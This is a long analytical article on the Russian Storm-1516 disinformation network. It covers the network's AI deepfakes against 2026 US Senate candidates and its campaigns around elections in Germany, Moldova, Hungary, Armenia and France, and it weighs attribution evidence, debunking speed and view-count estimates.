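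Darren Linvill's team found that the operation has repeatedly hired West African migrants in St Petersburg as actors, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). YAC News is openly partisan, but this part of its article is based on research by Clemson and reporting by NBC News.

### Three Senate candidates in October 2026

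The three known fakes about Senate candidates appeared within nine days. They targeted the Democrats James Talarico in Texas, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine. Some news reports name only Talarico and Brown because the Jackson video came out on 28 October, when those reports were already being published.

#### James Talarico

On 20 October an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted videos of a young man who said Talarico had sexually assaulted him in 2012 at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio. Talarico taught there from 2011 to 2013, and the real Lewis was in his class. Lewis denied everything in a phone interview the next day, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He called the video "very bad AI" and Talarico a great teacher. He thought someone had used pictures and posts from his Facebook page.

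Lead Stories ran both clips through a detection tool from the company Hive, which rated them more than 99 percent likely to be AI-generated. The man's lips and face also didn't quite match the sound, and his body hardly moved. Lewis's denial is much stronger evidence than the tool's rating or these visual signs, since he is the person the video is supposed to show.

The plot is almost the same as in the Walz video, in which a former pupil whose identity was stolen accuses a teacher turned politician. The main difference is that the operators no longer needed a man to play the pupil, because with enough photographs they could use a version of the real pupil's face.

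#### Sherrod Brown

Six days later the operators, or someone copying them, used an account called X_Global_tv to post a one-minute report that seemed to come from WOIO, a Cleveland television station known as 19 News. The report said that four former members of Brown's staff had accused him of sexual assault between 2019 and 2024, when he was a senator.

The video opens with genuine footage, which Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026) traced to a 21 October broadcast about an attack advertisement in the race for governor. The makers kept the presenter, her first few words and the time and temperature in the corner of the screen, then continued with a synthetic voice. They also had the supposed victims say they had told nobody because they feared nobody would believe them, which gives viewers a reason for the lack of earlier complaints.

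The video included pictures of real former staff, including Haya Akbik, who had been an intern in Brown's office. She told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up" (MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, 2026). She objected to the use of her name and reputation and to the harm to Brown.

#### Troy Jackson

The Jackson video imitated WABI, a TV station in Maine. It claimed that Jackson, a logger, had threatened to cut disobedient staff in half with his axe. The next day, Lead Stories' *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026) reported that WABI's general manager said the video was fabricated and that the station had asked X to remove it.

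Hive's tool estimated a 99.1 percent chance that the speech was AI-generated, but only a 12.3 percent chance that the video was. These scores fit the method used against Brown, a false soundtrack over mostly real pictures. Someone who tested only the images would have had little reason to suspect a fake.

### Who made the 2026 videos

Graphika, a social network analysis company, attributed the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 "with high confidence" on 21 October, according to *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026). Alethea and Clemson University reached the same conclusion, NBC News reported. On the day the Brown video appeared, gnidaproject attributed it to Storm-1516, and NewsGuard did the same on 27 October.

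These groups mostly examined the same video formats and the same accounts spreading the videos, so their agreement counts for less than that of five independent investigations would. The accounts are the better evidence. Linvill told the Associated Press that accounts sharing the new videos had shared earlier Storm-1516 material. The account ROYALMRBADNEWS, which had already spread the network's stories about Armenia and the Baltic states, posted the Brown video less than eight hours after it first appeared.

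The evidence that Storm-1516 made the Jackson video is weaker. The station and Lead Stories did not say who made it, and the attribution comes from YAC News. It is probably correct, because the video resembles the Brown video, which was released two days earlier. But the Brown fake had already been in the news, and anyone with a voice generator could have copied the idea.

YAC News also writes that no published evidence shows contact between Storm-1516 and Trump's campaign or any Republican organisation. The site is hostile to Trump, so it would have had good reason to report such contact.

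### How far the videos travelled

The Talarico accusation spread the most widely. Shalev, who writes a partisan newsletter, reports that somebody set up the false Lewis account in September and left it idle for a month. Fifteen bots then shared the post at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. The post had more than 500,000 views by the next day. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that one post had passed 1.3 million views by 23 October.

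Bloomberg reported in October that Russian bots were inflating view counts on X for fake videos about the midterms. Some posts gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then gained no more, with almost no likes or reposts. The Talarico post doesn't fit this pattern if both figures refer to the same post, because its count more than doubled after the first day. Some of its views could still be artificial.

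The reports on the Brown and Jackson videos include no view counts. X removed the first posts about Talarico and Brown and suspended the accounts behind them, but on 27 October the Associated Press still found copies, some with hundreds of shares.

#### Matryoshka's celebrity deepfakes

Networks other than Storm-1516 made many of the Russian videos about the midterms. From early September, the Bot Blocker project, which tracks pro-Russian bots, warned about deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. Bot Blocker attributed them to one of these networks, Matryoshka.

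*Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) describes more than one Kremlin-backed group returning to tactics from earlier elections.

### Which warnings came faster

The public learned about most of these fakes within a day or two, except for the Harris and Walz stories of 2024. The warnings came from different sources in the two elections.

| Fake | First appeared | Who publicly blamed Russia or Storm-1516 | Delay |
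|---|---|---|---|
| Harris hit-and-run | Early September 2024 | Microsoft, 17 September | About two weeks |
| Walz abuse claim | Mid-October 2024 | ODNI, 22 October | About a week |
| Pennsylvania ballots | 24 October 2024 | ODNI, FBI and CISA, 25 October | One day |
| Georgia voter | 31 October 2024 | ODNI, FBI and CISA, 1 November | One day |
| Talarico abuse claim | 20 October 2026 | Graphika, 21 October | One day |
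| Brown assault claim | 26 October 2026 | gnidaproject, 26 October | About three hours |
| Jackson axe threat | 28 October 2026 | YAC News, by 2 November | Up to five days |

The table lists attributions, but denials sometimes came sooner. WABI, for example, disowned the Jackson video after a day. Its denial was probably more useful to Maine voters than the attribution to a Russian operation.

In 2024 federal agencies published findings about individual videos under their own names. In 2026 the main news from American intelligence came through two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes. They told Politico about a classified report that found Moscow was using AI to undermine trust in candidates and the elections. Warner and Himes also thought Russia could target Republicans who support Ukraine, though all three known Senate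 targets were Democrats. The agencies had found no proven attempt to hack election systems or campaign networks.

The warning was general, so a voter who had just watched the Talarico video could not learn from it whether that video was fake. CISA did not answer when the Associated Press asked about the videos, and by then the government had closed several of the units that dealt with foreign disinformation. Researchers, fact-checkers and the victims did most of the work of identifying fakes, which officials had helped with in 2024.

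They were at least as fast. gnidaproject posted about the Brown video at about 10:16 p.m. UTC, judging by the post number, which encodes the time. That was a little over three hours after the video appeared and four hours before ROYALMRBADNEWS shared it. But gnidaproject is an anonymous research group without the FBI's authority, and its warning evidently did not stop ROYALMRBADNEWS, a regular distributor, from sharing the video.

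### Quality, and Bloomberg's forecast

The newer fakes required fewer resources to make but were not obviously more convincing. The video of the supposed attack on a Trump supporter needed several performers and a place to film, while the 2026 videos needed only a photograph, a news clip and a synthetic voice. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake".

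The operators seem to have done some research. They found a real pupil from Talarico's class, real people from Brown's office and local stations that voters in Ohio and Maine would recognise. The axe threat was absurd, but it was chosen to fit a logger. Such details make a story easier to believe at first, but real people can then deny it. Fact-checkers could consult Lewis, Akbik and both stations' records, whereas the hit-and-run story, which used an invented news outlet, gave them no such sources.

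Judging by the fakes identified so far, Bloomberg's spring 2026 forecast of a heavier campaign before the midterms has not come true for Storm-1516. Three videos are known from a fortnight, compared with the twelve operations VIGINUM counted, and none is reported to have reached a clearly larger audience than the most successful fakes of 2024. The forecast was reasonable, since the network's output had doubled in a year. But the operators were also busy in Europe, and a midterm election gives them hundreds of local candidates to target instead of one known nationwide.

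The two totals are not quite comparable, either. VIGINUM published its count six months after the 2024 election, so it had time to find operations that few people noticed when they happened. The 2026 total comes from reports written in the final two weeks of the campaign, so it probably leaves out fakes that failed to spread and any released in the last days before the vote. The forecast looks more accurate if it covers all Russian operations, because Matryoshka had been posting celebrity deepfakes for weeks before Storm-1516's first known video about a Senate candidate.

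## Interference in European and Armenian elections, 2023–2026

Storm-1516 has tried to influence votes in at least six countries: the United States, Germany, Moldova, Hungary, Armenia and France. Meduza's summary of Bloomberg's findings covers the first five, and the network also spread fakes about the French municipal elections of March 2026. A count of "at least seven" would have to include a less clear case. The strongest is the European Parliament election of June 2024, which Facta lists among the targets VIGINUM found, but that vote took place in every EU country. Canada is another possibility, since one of the network's websites posed as a campaign for Alberta's independence.

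Researchers have counted the fakes in different ways. *Still marching on(line)*, by Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues, lists 17 false stories from the three months before Moldova's vote, including five from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. DFRLab's Armenian total covers more than a year. Huet and colleagues' figures for Germany and France include all false claims about each country, not only those about elections.

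| Country | Vote | Fakes found | Main claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal election, February 2025 | 12 claims in all of 2025 | Leading politicians are sex offenders, and officials destroy far-right votes | Friedrich Merz became chancellor; the far-right AfD doubled its share |
| Moldova | Parliamentary election, 28 September 2025 | 17 stories | President Maia Sandu and her party are corrupt and rig elections | Her party won 50.2 percent and a majority of seats |
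| Hungary | Parliamentary election, April 2026 | Several dozen items | Opposition leader Péter Magyar and his party are disreputable | Viktor Orbán lost to Magyar |
| Armenia | Parliamentary election, 7 June 2026 | 45 campaigns | Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan is selling the country to Turkey | His party won 49.8 percent and 64 of 105 seats |
| France | Municipal elections, March 2026 | 21 claims, January 2025–February 2026 | President Emmanuel Macron is corrupt or depraved | Thousands of separate local results |

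The side the fakes seemed designed to help gained votes in Germany, lost power in Hungary and stayed in opposition in Moldova and Armenia. These results don't show how much influence the network had, because nobody knows how people would have voted without the fakes. Without them, Orbán might have lost by more and the AfD might still have doubled its share. Russia also used other means at the same time. *Armenia's Election* (2026), by the London defence think tank RUSI, says Russia combined propaganda with diplomatic and economic pressure in Armenia.

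### Germany

Before the federal election, the operators mostly attacked the Greens and the Christian Democrats (CDU), both strong supporters of Ukraine. One video accused Robert Habeck, the Greens' leading candidate, of abusing a young woman years earlier. Daniel Gugger, the Swiss-based influencer who spreads much of the network's material in German, posted it on 6 December 2024. According to Gnida Project, he defended the post before deleting it, saying that the girl in the video sounded very convincing and that hardly anyone would dare to make such an accusation openly. In September 2025 he published a cease-and-desist letter from Habeck's lawyer.

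The Foundation to Battle Injustice released a video with similar accusations against Merz, then the CDU's candidate for chancellor, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Alliance4Europe's *Storm-1516 and R-FBI* reports that accounts affiliated with the AfD, including a member of parliament's, shared the foundation's material. They had an obvious political reason to share it, and their posts are not evidence that they knew where it came from.

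The operators also used the deepfake of a former adviser to Marcus Faber, the defence committee's chairman, to call Faber a Russian agent. The accusation is strange coming from Russian propagandists, but it could damage him, especially among voters who supported Ukraine.

Other stories started from real news. On 13 September 2024 Germany and Kenya signed an agreement under which Germany would accept several thousand qualified Kenyan workers and Kenya would take back migrants who were in Germany illegally. In the fake version Šlerka describes, Germany would accept 1.9 million workers, and 750,000 Kenyans would get fast-track citizenship. Anyone who looked up the agreement would have found genuine reports of it, and might not have checked the numbers.

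A few days before the vote, a two-minute video on X appeared to show somebody destroying ballots cast for the AfD. German security services attributed it to Storm-1516. The video closely resembled the Pennsylvania ballot video of four months earlier. A fake like this can be useful whether the party does well or badly, since its supporters can believe that fraud reduced its vote.

#### Fakes about Merz as chancellor

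The German campaign, which Germany formally blamed on Russia in December 2025, continued after the election. Huet and colleagues found 13 false claims about Germany between January 2025 and February 2026, eight of which targeted Merz personally. One was that he had assaulted a sex worker from Ghana. Another was that he had approved a stadium in Brazil costing more than a billion euros to apologize for rude remarks about the country.

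The story claiming that Merz had injured an airport worker with his private plane included a video of the supposed victim, "James Okafor". A manager at the airport in Lydd, southern England, said that no such person had worked there and no such accident had happened. The article appeared two days before the German parliament passed a budget with €3 billion in extra aid for Ukraine. The vote may explain the timing, but the operators published so often that some stories were bound to coincide with important votes.

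#### The state elections of 2026

Hock reports that Storm-1516 also tried to stir up feeling before the 2026 state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, but he does not describe any of the fakes. One earlier story may have been part of the same effort. In March 2026, a website imitating Politico claimed that Germany was preparing to take in 400,000 Palestinian refugees, mainly in its eastern regions, where both states are located. However, Gnida Project, which recorded the story, does not connect it to either election, and the claim would have annoyed voters elsewhere too.

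### Moldova

In Moldova, a former Soviet republic between Romania and Ukraine, the operators concentrated on Sandu and her pro-European Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS). In June 2025, the Foundation to Battle Injustice claimed that Sandu was making billions from drugs, weapons and human trafficking. Storm-1516's own stories followed on 21 July, starting with the claim that the Soros Foundation had paid her €10 million to promote "LGBT propaganda".

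On 30 July, a claim appeared that Sandu had bought illegally obtained sperm samples from Hollywood actors. A clone of the British celebrity magazine *OK!* published its only planted story the same day. Nazari and colleagues think such attacks played on gender stereotypes to portray Sandu as incompetent and evil.

In a story from 4 August, a website called EU Files claimed that PAS politicians had sold off Moldova's electricity in return for a €15 million donation from a nonexistent Romanian mining company. The story contrasted the politicians' supposed wealth with the blackouts ordinary Moldovans faced. At least 30 X accounts spread it within hours. EU Files had published about 200 articles in less than a week, and this was the only original one.

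#### From personal scandal to the vote itself

From mid-August the stories were more often about the election and the war. On 18 August a woman posing as an election worker in Chisinau, the capital, showed ballots already marked for PAS and said the government had ordered it. On 4 September the operators claimed that Sandu had declared a military emergency and banned men aged 25 to 50 from leaving the country. On 10 September they claimed that Britain was planning to attack Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, with Ukrainian troops.

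On 18 and 19 September the operators used a near-copy of the PAS campaign website, with an added page of false promises to raise the retirement age and income tax, conscript women and lengthen military service. This was potentially more harmful than a story about sperm samples, because a government could do these things and the page looked like the party's own.

The last stories appeared in the week before the vote. One from 22 September claimed that postal ballots for Moldovans in the United States left out two opposition parties. On 27 September, the day before the election, a video showed someone burning ballots with the "wrong" votes. Gnida Project also lists three election-day fakes about electoral fraud, but attributes them to Storm-1516 only with low confidence.

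The Ukrainian Week mentions a post with a fabricated story about Sandu that had at least 2.3 million views and was still on X without a warning label in June 2026, but does not say which story it was. Nazari and colleagues give a similar figure, 2.4 million views, for a post of the ballot video by a fan account for Ivanka Trump. View counts don't normally go down, so these are probably two different posts, unless one of the figures is approximate.

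#### The audience at home and abroad

The woman in the ballot video spoke Romanian, Moldova's main language, but the subtitles and posts were in English. Nazari and colleagues concluded that the people who spread the video were trying to reach English speakers. American conservatives, for example, cannot vote in Moldova, but the video might make them less willing to support its government.

The network also tried to reach Moldovans through Romanian-language websites. Gnida Project found at least 175 sites, but only 75 clearly promoted Storm-1516's stories. The other 100 seem to have promoted articles from Moldova 24 and several other outlets. The total is therefore a better measure of the infrastructure's size than of the number of places where Moldovans could have seen the fakes.

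Most of the sites went offline in the days before the vote. After PAS won, the operators released only one more story about the election, on 9 October, which used edited dashcam footage of polling stations in Verona, Italy. They then stopped targeting Moldova, and Matryoshka and the Social Design Agency nearly stopped their work there too. This is good evidence that the election was the main reason for all three campaigns.

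### Hungary

Orbán, the Kremlin's preferred candidate in Hungary, had already been in office for years, and the fakes attacked Magyar and his party, Tisza. Bloomberg counted several dozen items, many more than the five Hungarian campaigns in Gnida Project's list for March 2026. Gnida Project had described other Hungarian fakes separately, and its list ends before Hungary voted in April. Bloomberg may also have counted different versions of a story as separate items.

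Around 1 March a fabricated video showed Magyar standing up in church with dirty trousers, which the posts blamed on drug use. On 19 March another video claimed that Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, a Tisza politician, had helped Ukrainian military recruiters find Hungarians to fight in the war. An eleven-minute "exposé" of Magyar and Tisza appeared around the same time. On 28 March the operators accused the party's vice-president, Ágnes Forsthoffer, of trafficking people for Jeffrey Epstein.

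The story that Magyar had insulted Donald Trump also claimed that Magyar would withdraw from recent deals with the United States. It could have worried Hungarians who valued Orbán's good relations with Trump. It could also have appealed to Trump's supporters in America, as could the "Istvan Toth" articles, one of which called the United States "Europe's only hope".

Clemson's Media Forensics Hub found that some of the X accounts spreading the Hungarian fakes were commercial marketing accounts that had switched from advertising to political messages. Many had links to Nigeria or other African countries. The researchers concluded that somebody was probably paying them. DFRLab later found that at least seven of these accounts also promoted fakes about Armenia.

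#### Other campaigns for Orbán

Storm-1516 was one of several efforts to help Orbán. Gnida Project summarises press reports that the Kremlin had sent advisers linked to the GRU to Hungary and that officers of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had proposed staging an attempt on Orbán's life. Matryoshka spread anti-Ukrainian material. NewsGuard found hundreds of AI-generated TikTok videos that praised Orbán or attacked his opponents.

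EDMO's *Orban has been defeated, but what comes next* (2026) describes a Facebook profile registered on 30 March with a picture of a Russian man. Within days it had run more than 30 advertisements promoting pro-government content and AI videos against Tisza, despite Facebook's ban on political advertising. Nobody has linked this profile to Storm-1516. An AI video about Magyar that Hungarians saw that spring could easily have come from someone other than the network.

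### Armenia

Between April 2025 and April 2026, Storm-1516 targeted Armenia more than any other country, according to ISD's *All operations on Armenia* (2026). The Odessa Journal reported that the first wave, in April 2025, included a fabricated video in which a minor accused Pashinyan of abuse. By the June 2026 election, the operators had also accused him or his government of running brothels, trafficking organs and giving away the country's water.

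#### Turkey, Islam and the Church

Pashinyan was trying to normalise relations with Azerbaijan and with Turkey, where the Ottoman authorities carried out the Armenian genocide, so many of the fakes presented him as a traitor. In October 2025 the operators claimed that he had agreed to give Azerbaijan a large part of Syunik, Armenia's southernmost province. In December they claimed that Turkey would get exclusive use of the River Aras for 99 years, free of charge.

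A smaller false story, also from December, claimed that the government would remove Mount Ararat from banknotes and the national coat of arms. The mountain is an Armenian national symbol but stands in Turkey. The story exaggerated a real decision that many Armenians disliked, as the government had removed the mountain's image from border stamps.

The operators also exploited Pashinyan's conflict with the Armenian Apostolic Church. In November 2025 they claimed, within a week, that he had cancelled a giant statue of Jesus and that the state would pay for ten mosques. Some of their stories were inconsistent with one another. On 2 February 2026 they claimed that he would lead Armenia's first pride parade, on a holiday that celebrates motherhood. Four days later they claimed that his government was planning to ban abortion to please conservatives.

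#### The mansion and the priest

One of the reports that Sofiya Zakharova passed on was about Pashinyan's invented mansion in Marseille. The story resembles the network's many stories about Zelensky's houses. Marseille was a sensible choice because its large Armenian community would make a villa there seem more plausible.

The fake priest appeared in one of the Foundation to Battle Injustice's "investigations". He called himself Gevorg Khachatryan and said the Armenian authorities had kidnapped and tortured him. The Armenian news outlet CivilNet concluded that the makers of the "investigation" had used AI to alter his face.

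Gnida Project then compared the priest with "Aziz Yerganian", the nonexistent journalist whose name appeared on a Turkish article about a supposed law to protect Islam. Face-comparison software found the two almost identical. The makers may have based both characters on one real man, or put the journalist's face on the priest. Either way, the match is good evidence that the foundation and Storm-1516 shared material, but it doesn't establish which of them made the faces.

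#### Websites in Armenian, posts in English

DFRLab studied a sample of fifteen campaigns about Armenia on X and found that 91 percent of the posts were in English. Only two of the campaigns used any Armenian. DFRLab concluded that the operation was mainly trying to change how the outside world, including the Armenian diaspora, saw the country.

That conclusion fits the posts on X better than the websites. DFRLab also examined 18 Armenian-language sites that CheckFirst (2026), a Finnish research company, had attributed to Storm-1516. All 18 gave their pictures random names made from the same unusual set of characters, which suggests that the sites shared one custom-made publishing tool. On 13 May, 15 of the sites received the same picture within about 45 minutes, for an article in which unnamed American journalists accused Pashinyan of "economic terrorism". Articles in Armenian would persuade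 few Americans, so at least part of the campaign was aimed at people who read Armenian.

The operators also took over abandoned Armenian web addresses, which can rank higher in search results than new ones. One had belonged to a news company and another to a travel agency, and both were registered again in late 2025. On these two sites and a third, otherwise fluent Armenian sentences contained Russian words, some with Armenian grammatical endings. DFRLab suspects the text was automatically translated from Russian.

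In late May an X account posted a screenshot that seemed to show someone offering a French user €100 to share a video about Pashinyan. Nobody has confirmed that the offer was real, but the sum is close to what Simeon Boikov paid AlphaFox78's owner in 2024.

#### The result

Pashinyan's party, Civil Contract, can govern alone but lacks the majority needed to change the constitution, according to *Pashinyan's party wins parliamentary elections* (2026) from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute. This will make peace with Azerbaijan harder. Polskie Radio's *Armenia's ruling party wins election, but pro-Russian opposition gains ground* (2026) reports that the party's share of the vote fell from 54 percent in 2021 and that pro-Russian groups did better than expected.

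Russia could count that as a partial success, but voters had other reasons to turn away from a prime minister who had been in power since 2018 and was making an unpopular peace. DFRLab also found that Armenian media had been resilient to content from Russian sources. The fakes may still have reached people through social media.

### France

The operators have attacked Macron more personally than most other leaders. Ten of the 21 French claims that Huet and colleagues found were about him or his wife, Brigitte. In October 2025 the operators used the stolen name of a *Le Monde* journalist on an article claiming that he was building a luxury bunker for €148 million. Later that month they accused him of organising a party with minors for Merz at Fort de Brégançon, the French president's summer residence. In December they claimed that he had lost a testicle in a jet-ski accident.

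The forged emails between Epstein and Jean-Luc Brunel appeared on 4 February 2026. They were dated May 2017, the month Macron first became president, and described him as a frequent guest at Epstein's Paris home. The French foreign ministry answered through French Response, an X account it uses to rebut foreign disinformation. Huet and colleagues searched the hundreds of real emails between Epstein and Brunel and found no mention of Macron.

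Some of the French stories were about corruption or farming rather than sex or luxury. In January 2026 a copy of the Ukrainian anti-corruption agency's website carried a claim that French and Ukrainian officials had stolen €2 billion meant for fighter jets. In February a supposed farmer blamed Ukrainian grain for a cattle disease, on a site that copied an agricultural news outlet. A French official told Huet and colleagues that the operators "read our press" and understood the country's debates well. The farming story supports this, since French farmers had been protesting and many already saw Ukrainian produce as unwelcome competition.

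#### The municipal elections

The clearest fake about the municipal elections targeted Pierre-Yves Bournazel, a candidate for mayor of Paris. Around 5 March, a copy of his campaign website carried the false claim that he wanted to turn the Centre Pompidou, a modern art museum, into a shelter for homeless migrants. The web address combined his name with President Macron's, and according to the story Macron supported the plan, so it could damage both men.

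CheckFirst found that 17 domain names had hosted fake news sites about these elections before the operators used them against Armenia. Reusing them made sense because the domains were still paid for after France had voted, and Armenia's election was less than three months away.

VIGINUM had prepared for such attacks by publishing a guide to help local politicians recognise influence campaigns. Such a guide is probably more useful to a mayoral candidate than to a president, because the candidate may have only a few staff and no press office.

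#### The presidential election of 2027

French officials have also warned of disinformation before the 2027 presidential election. There is little evidence that Storm-1516 has begun to target that race. Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term, so stories about his IQ or his bunker can affect the election only indirectly, by discrediting his allies. Gnida Project's lists from October 2025 to March 2026 contain no French story about a possible successor. The operators do have the websites, stolen bylines and distributors they would need for such a campaign.

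### What the campaigns have in common

Corruption and sexual misconduct come up in almost every country. Election fraud is less common than the American, German and Moldovan campaigns would suggest.

| Country | Corruption | Sexual crime | Election fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Drone alarms at airports staged to benefit a defence company | Habeck abused a young woman | Someone destroyed AfD ballots |
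| Moldova | PAS sold the country's electricity for a donation | PAS exploited minors through its youth groups | Officials marked ballots for PAS in advance |
| Hungary | No clear example | Forsthoffer trafficked people for Epstein | No clear example |
| Armenia | Pashinyan owned a mansion in Marseille | Pashinyan abused a minor | No clear example |
| France | Macron spent €148 million on a bunker | Macron appeared in Epstein's emails | No clear example |

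The operators had reason to avoid stories about rigged ballots in Hungary, because Orbán's government was in charge and viewers might have suspected his side of the fraud. That reason doesn't apply to Armenia, where Pashinyan governed and an accusation of fraud would have been easy to make, but DFRLab's description of the main themes there doesn't include one. Perhaps the operators thought Turkey and the Church were better subjects.

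Migration is nearly as common as the themes in the table. The operators falsely claimed that 1.9 million Kenyans were coming to Germany, that 250,000 refugees were coming to Armenia and that Paris was getting a migrant shelter. They also reused smaller ideas, such as the claim that a party planned to raise the retirement age. They used it against both PAS and the CDU, each time citing a page on a copy of the party's website. Another false story had France sending nuclear waste to Armenia and, three months later, chemical waste to Moldova, which let the operators attack two governments with one story.

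The operators usually took local details from things people were already arguing about, such as blackouts in Moldova or the Church in Armenia. This required some knowledge of each country, but often no more than a person could get from reading its news for a week. The Kenyan agreement and the Ararat stamps were both public before the operators used them.

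## How many people the fakes reach and whether they change minds

Storm-1516's stories have drawn more than 100 million views, but nobody has measured how many people saw them. There is no good evidence that they have changed an election result. Some have reached politicians, though, and they may do slower damage that is hard to measure.

### What a view on X records

X counts a view when it displays a post to a logged-in user, whether in the main feed, in search results or on a profile. The user doesn't have to follow the account, play the video or stop scrolling. Authors add to the count when they look at their own posts, and someone who sees a post on a laptop and later on a phone adds two views.

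Adding up view counts across posts makes the audience look even larger, because someone who follows ten accounts that share the same fake can add ten views. The network's distributors also post story after story to largely the same followers, so a total for several stories counts those people repeatedly. Bloomberg's October 2026 findings about the midterm videos suggest that automated accounts add views too. A keyword search for a story also returns posts that mock or debunk it, which researchers have to remove by hand.

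View counts also miss anyone who saw a screenshot, heard the story on a podcast or got it from a friend on WhatsApp. A story's audience could therefore be larger than its view count, though the number of people who saw the posts themselves is probably well below it.

### The main estimates

Meduza's summary of Bloomberg's investigation gives a total of more than 190 stories but no total for views. When NewsGuard named Dougan its "Disinformer of the Year" for 2024, it attributed 32 false narratives and more than 67 million views to the network. In November 2025, five of the network's claims reached 43 million views through 11,900 articles and posts on X and Telegram, according to NewsGuard findings reported by Euromaidan Press.

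VIGINUM gave no overall total for the 77 operations it studied, but wrote that the stories regularly reached several million combined views on X, and sometimes tens of millions. The Odessa Journal's *Russian Fake factory* includes a total from Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation for all Russian operations in 2025. A leaked report that Schemes examined contains the propagandists' own figure for the Dubai apartment story, which Bloomberg attributes to Storm-1516.

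| Source | What the figure covers | Period | Views | Average per story or operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 32 Storm-1516 narratives in 16 languages | To about the end of 2024 | More than 67 million | 2.1 million |
| NewsGuard, via Euromaidan Press | Five Storm-1516 claims | November 2025 | 43 million | 8.6 million |
| VIGINUM | Single Storm-1516 operations on X | August 2023–March 2025 | Often several million each | Not given |
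| Center for Countering Disinformation, via The Odessa Journal | 191 Russian operations of every kind | From January 2025 | At least 84.5 million | 440,000 |
| Leaked report, via Schemes | One story, the Dubai apartment | June 2025 | More than 10 million, with a possible reach of 86 million | Not applicable |

NewsGuard's average per story is four times higher in the later count. The stories may have spread further by then, or November 2025 could have been an unusually successful month for the network. The two counts also may not have covered the same platforms.

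The Ukrainian and American figures are hard to reconcile. The five claims NewsGuard tracked got half as many views in one month as the Ukrainian center counted for 191 operations since the start of the year. The center's total is a minimum, and the center probably missed many posts.

NewsGuard's average of 8.6 million views is not typical of Storm-1516's stories either. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have already spread, because debunking an obscure fake can give it publicity. Multiplying that average by Bloomberg's 190 stories would give 1.6 billion views, which is almost certainly far too high.

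Even 43 million views is a small part of what people watch about the war. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes 26 channels that posted political videos in English and Russian. YouTube and X count views differently, and the channels had more than a month to collect theirs, but the gap between 43 million and nearly two billion is too large for these differences to matter much.

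### From views to people

In November 2025 the operators created PageSix.now, a site resembling the *New York Post*'s gossip section, and used it to claim that Zelensky had bought Bill Cosby's former townhouse for $29 million. NewsGuard counted 19.8 million views across 5,087 posts. The number of people behind those views can be roughly estimated as

people = V × (1 − b) × (1 − d) ÷ r

where V is the number of views, b is the share from automated accounts, d is the share of the remaining views that went to debunking or mocking posts, and r is the number of times the average person saw the story. Multiplying the result by the share of people who noticed what the post claimed gives the number who took it in.

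X does not publish a count of distinct viewers, so the percentages below are guesses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views from automated accounts | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Remaining views on debunking or mocking posts | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Times each person saw the story | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| People who had it on their screen | 1.6 million | 4.8 million | 12.5 million |
| Share who took in the claim | 10% | 25% | 50% |
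| People who took it in | 160,000 | 1.2 million | 6.3 million |

The highest estimate is about 40 times the lowest, and the assumption about what share of people noticed the claim accounts for more of that gap than any other. The middle estimate is still a large audience for a fake that probably cost little to make. But these people could live anywhere in the world, so the number of voters reached in any one country would be much smaller.

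The same calculation for all five November claims would need another correction, because many people probably saw more than one of them.

### A few hits and many failures

Another fake from late 2025 shows how much a story's reach can depend on one post. After Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau announced a $100 million embezzlement investigation, the operators released a video in the bureau's style. It claimed that investigators had found $14 million in cash and foreign passports for Zelensky in the office of his former chief of staff. NewsGuard counted 4 million views across 4,300 posts. One post, from an account with a Wagner group profile picture, got 1.8 million of those views in a day, while the other posts averaged about 500 views each.

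Linvill and Warren found a similarly wide range among the network's first stories, which drew between 25 and 40,000 English-language posts each. Hock calls Storm-1516 one of Russia's most effective disinformation campaigns, but writes that its influencers gave it significant reach only "in some cases".

The successful stories usually spread fast. The video that accused Tim Walz of sexual assault got more than 5 million views on X in under 24 hours, according to VIGINUM. The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026) reports that the story linking Macron to Epstein got more than a million views before its website went offline the same day. Attention can fade quickly too. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors seed narratives to undermine Western military aid to Ukraine* (2025) describes two other pro-Kremlin stories that together got millions of views but lost popularity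 after a week.

AI may help some misleading posts from small accounts spread. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes. Compared with the other posts, the AI-generated ones came more often from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. They were also more often entertaining, which may partly explain why they spread. The study leaves out fakes that nobody flagged, and it doesn't prove that using AI made the posts spread.

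Disinformation networks can produce a lot of material and still reach few people. The Ukrainian Week describes Spamouflage, a Chinese network that Meta has called the largest known covert influence operation on social media. Its accounts often misuse English idioms and attract few real users. The article also describes a group of 629 TikTok accounts that tried to discredit mobilisation in Ukraine with false stories about recruitment centres. The stories got around 920,000 views, or fewer than 1,500 per account on average. Storm-1516 has an advantage because some of its distributors already have hundreds of thousands of followers.

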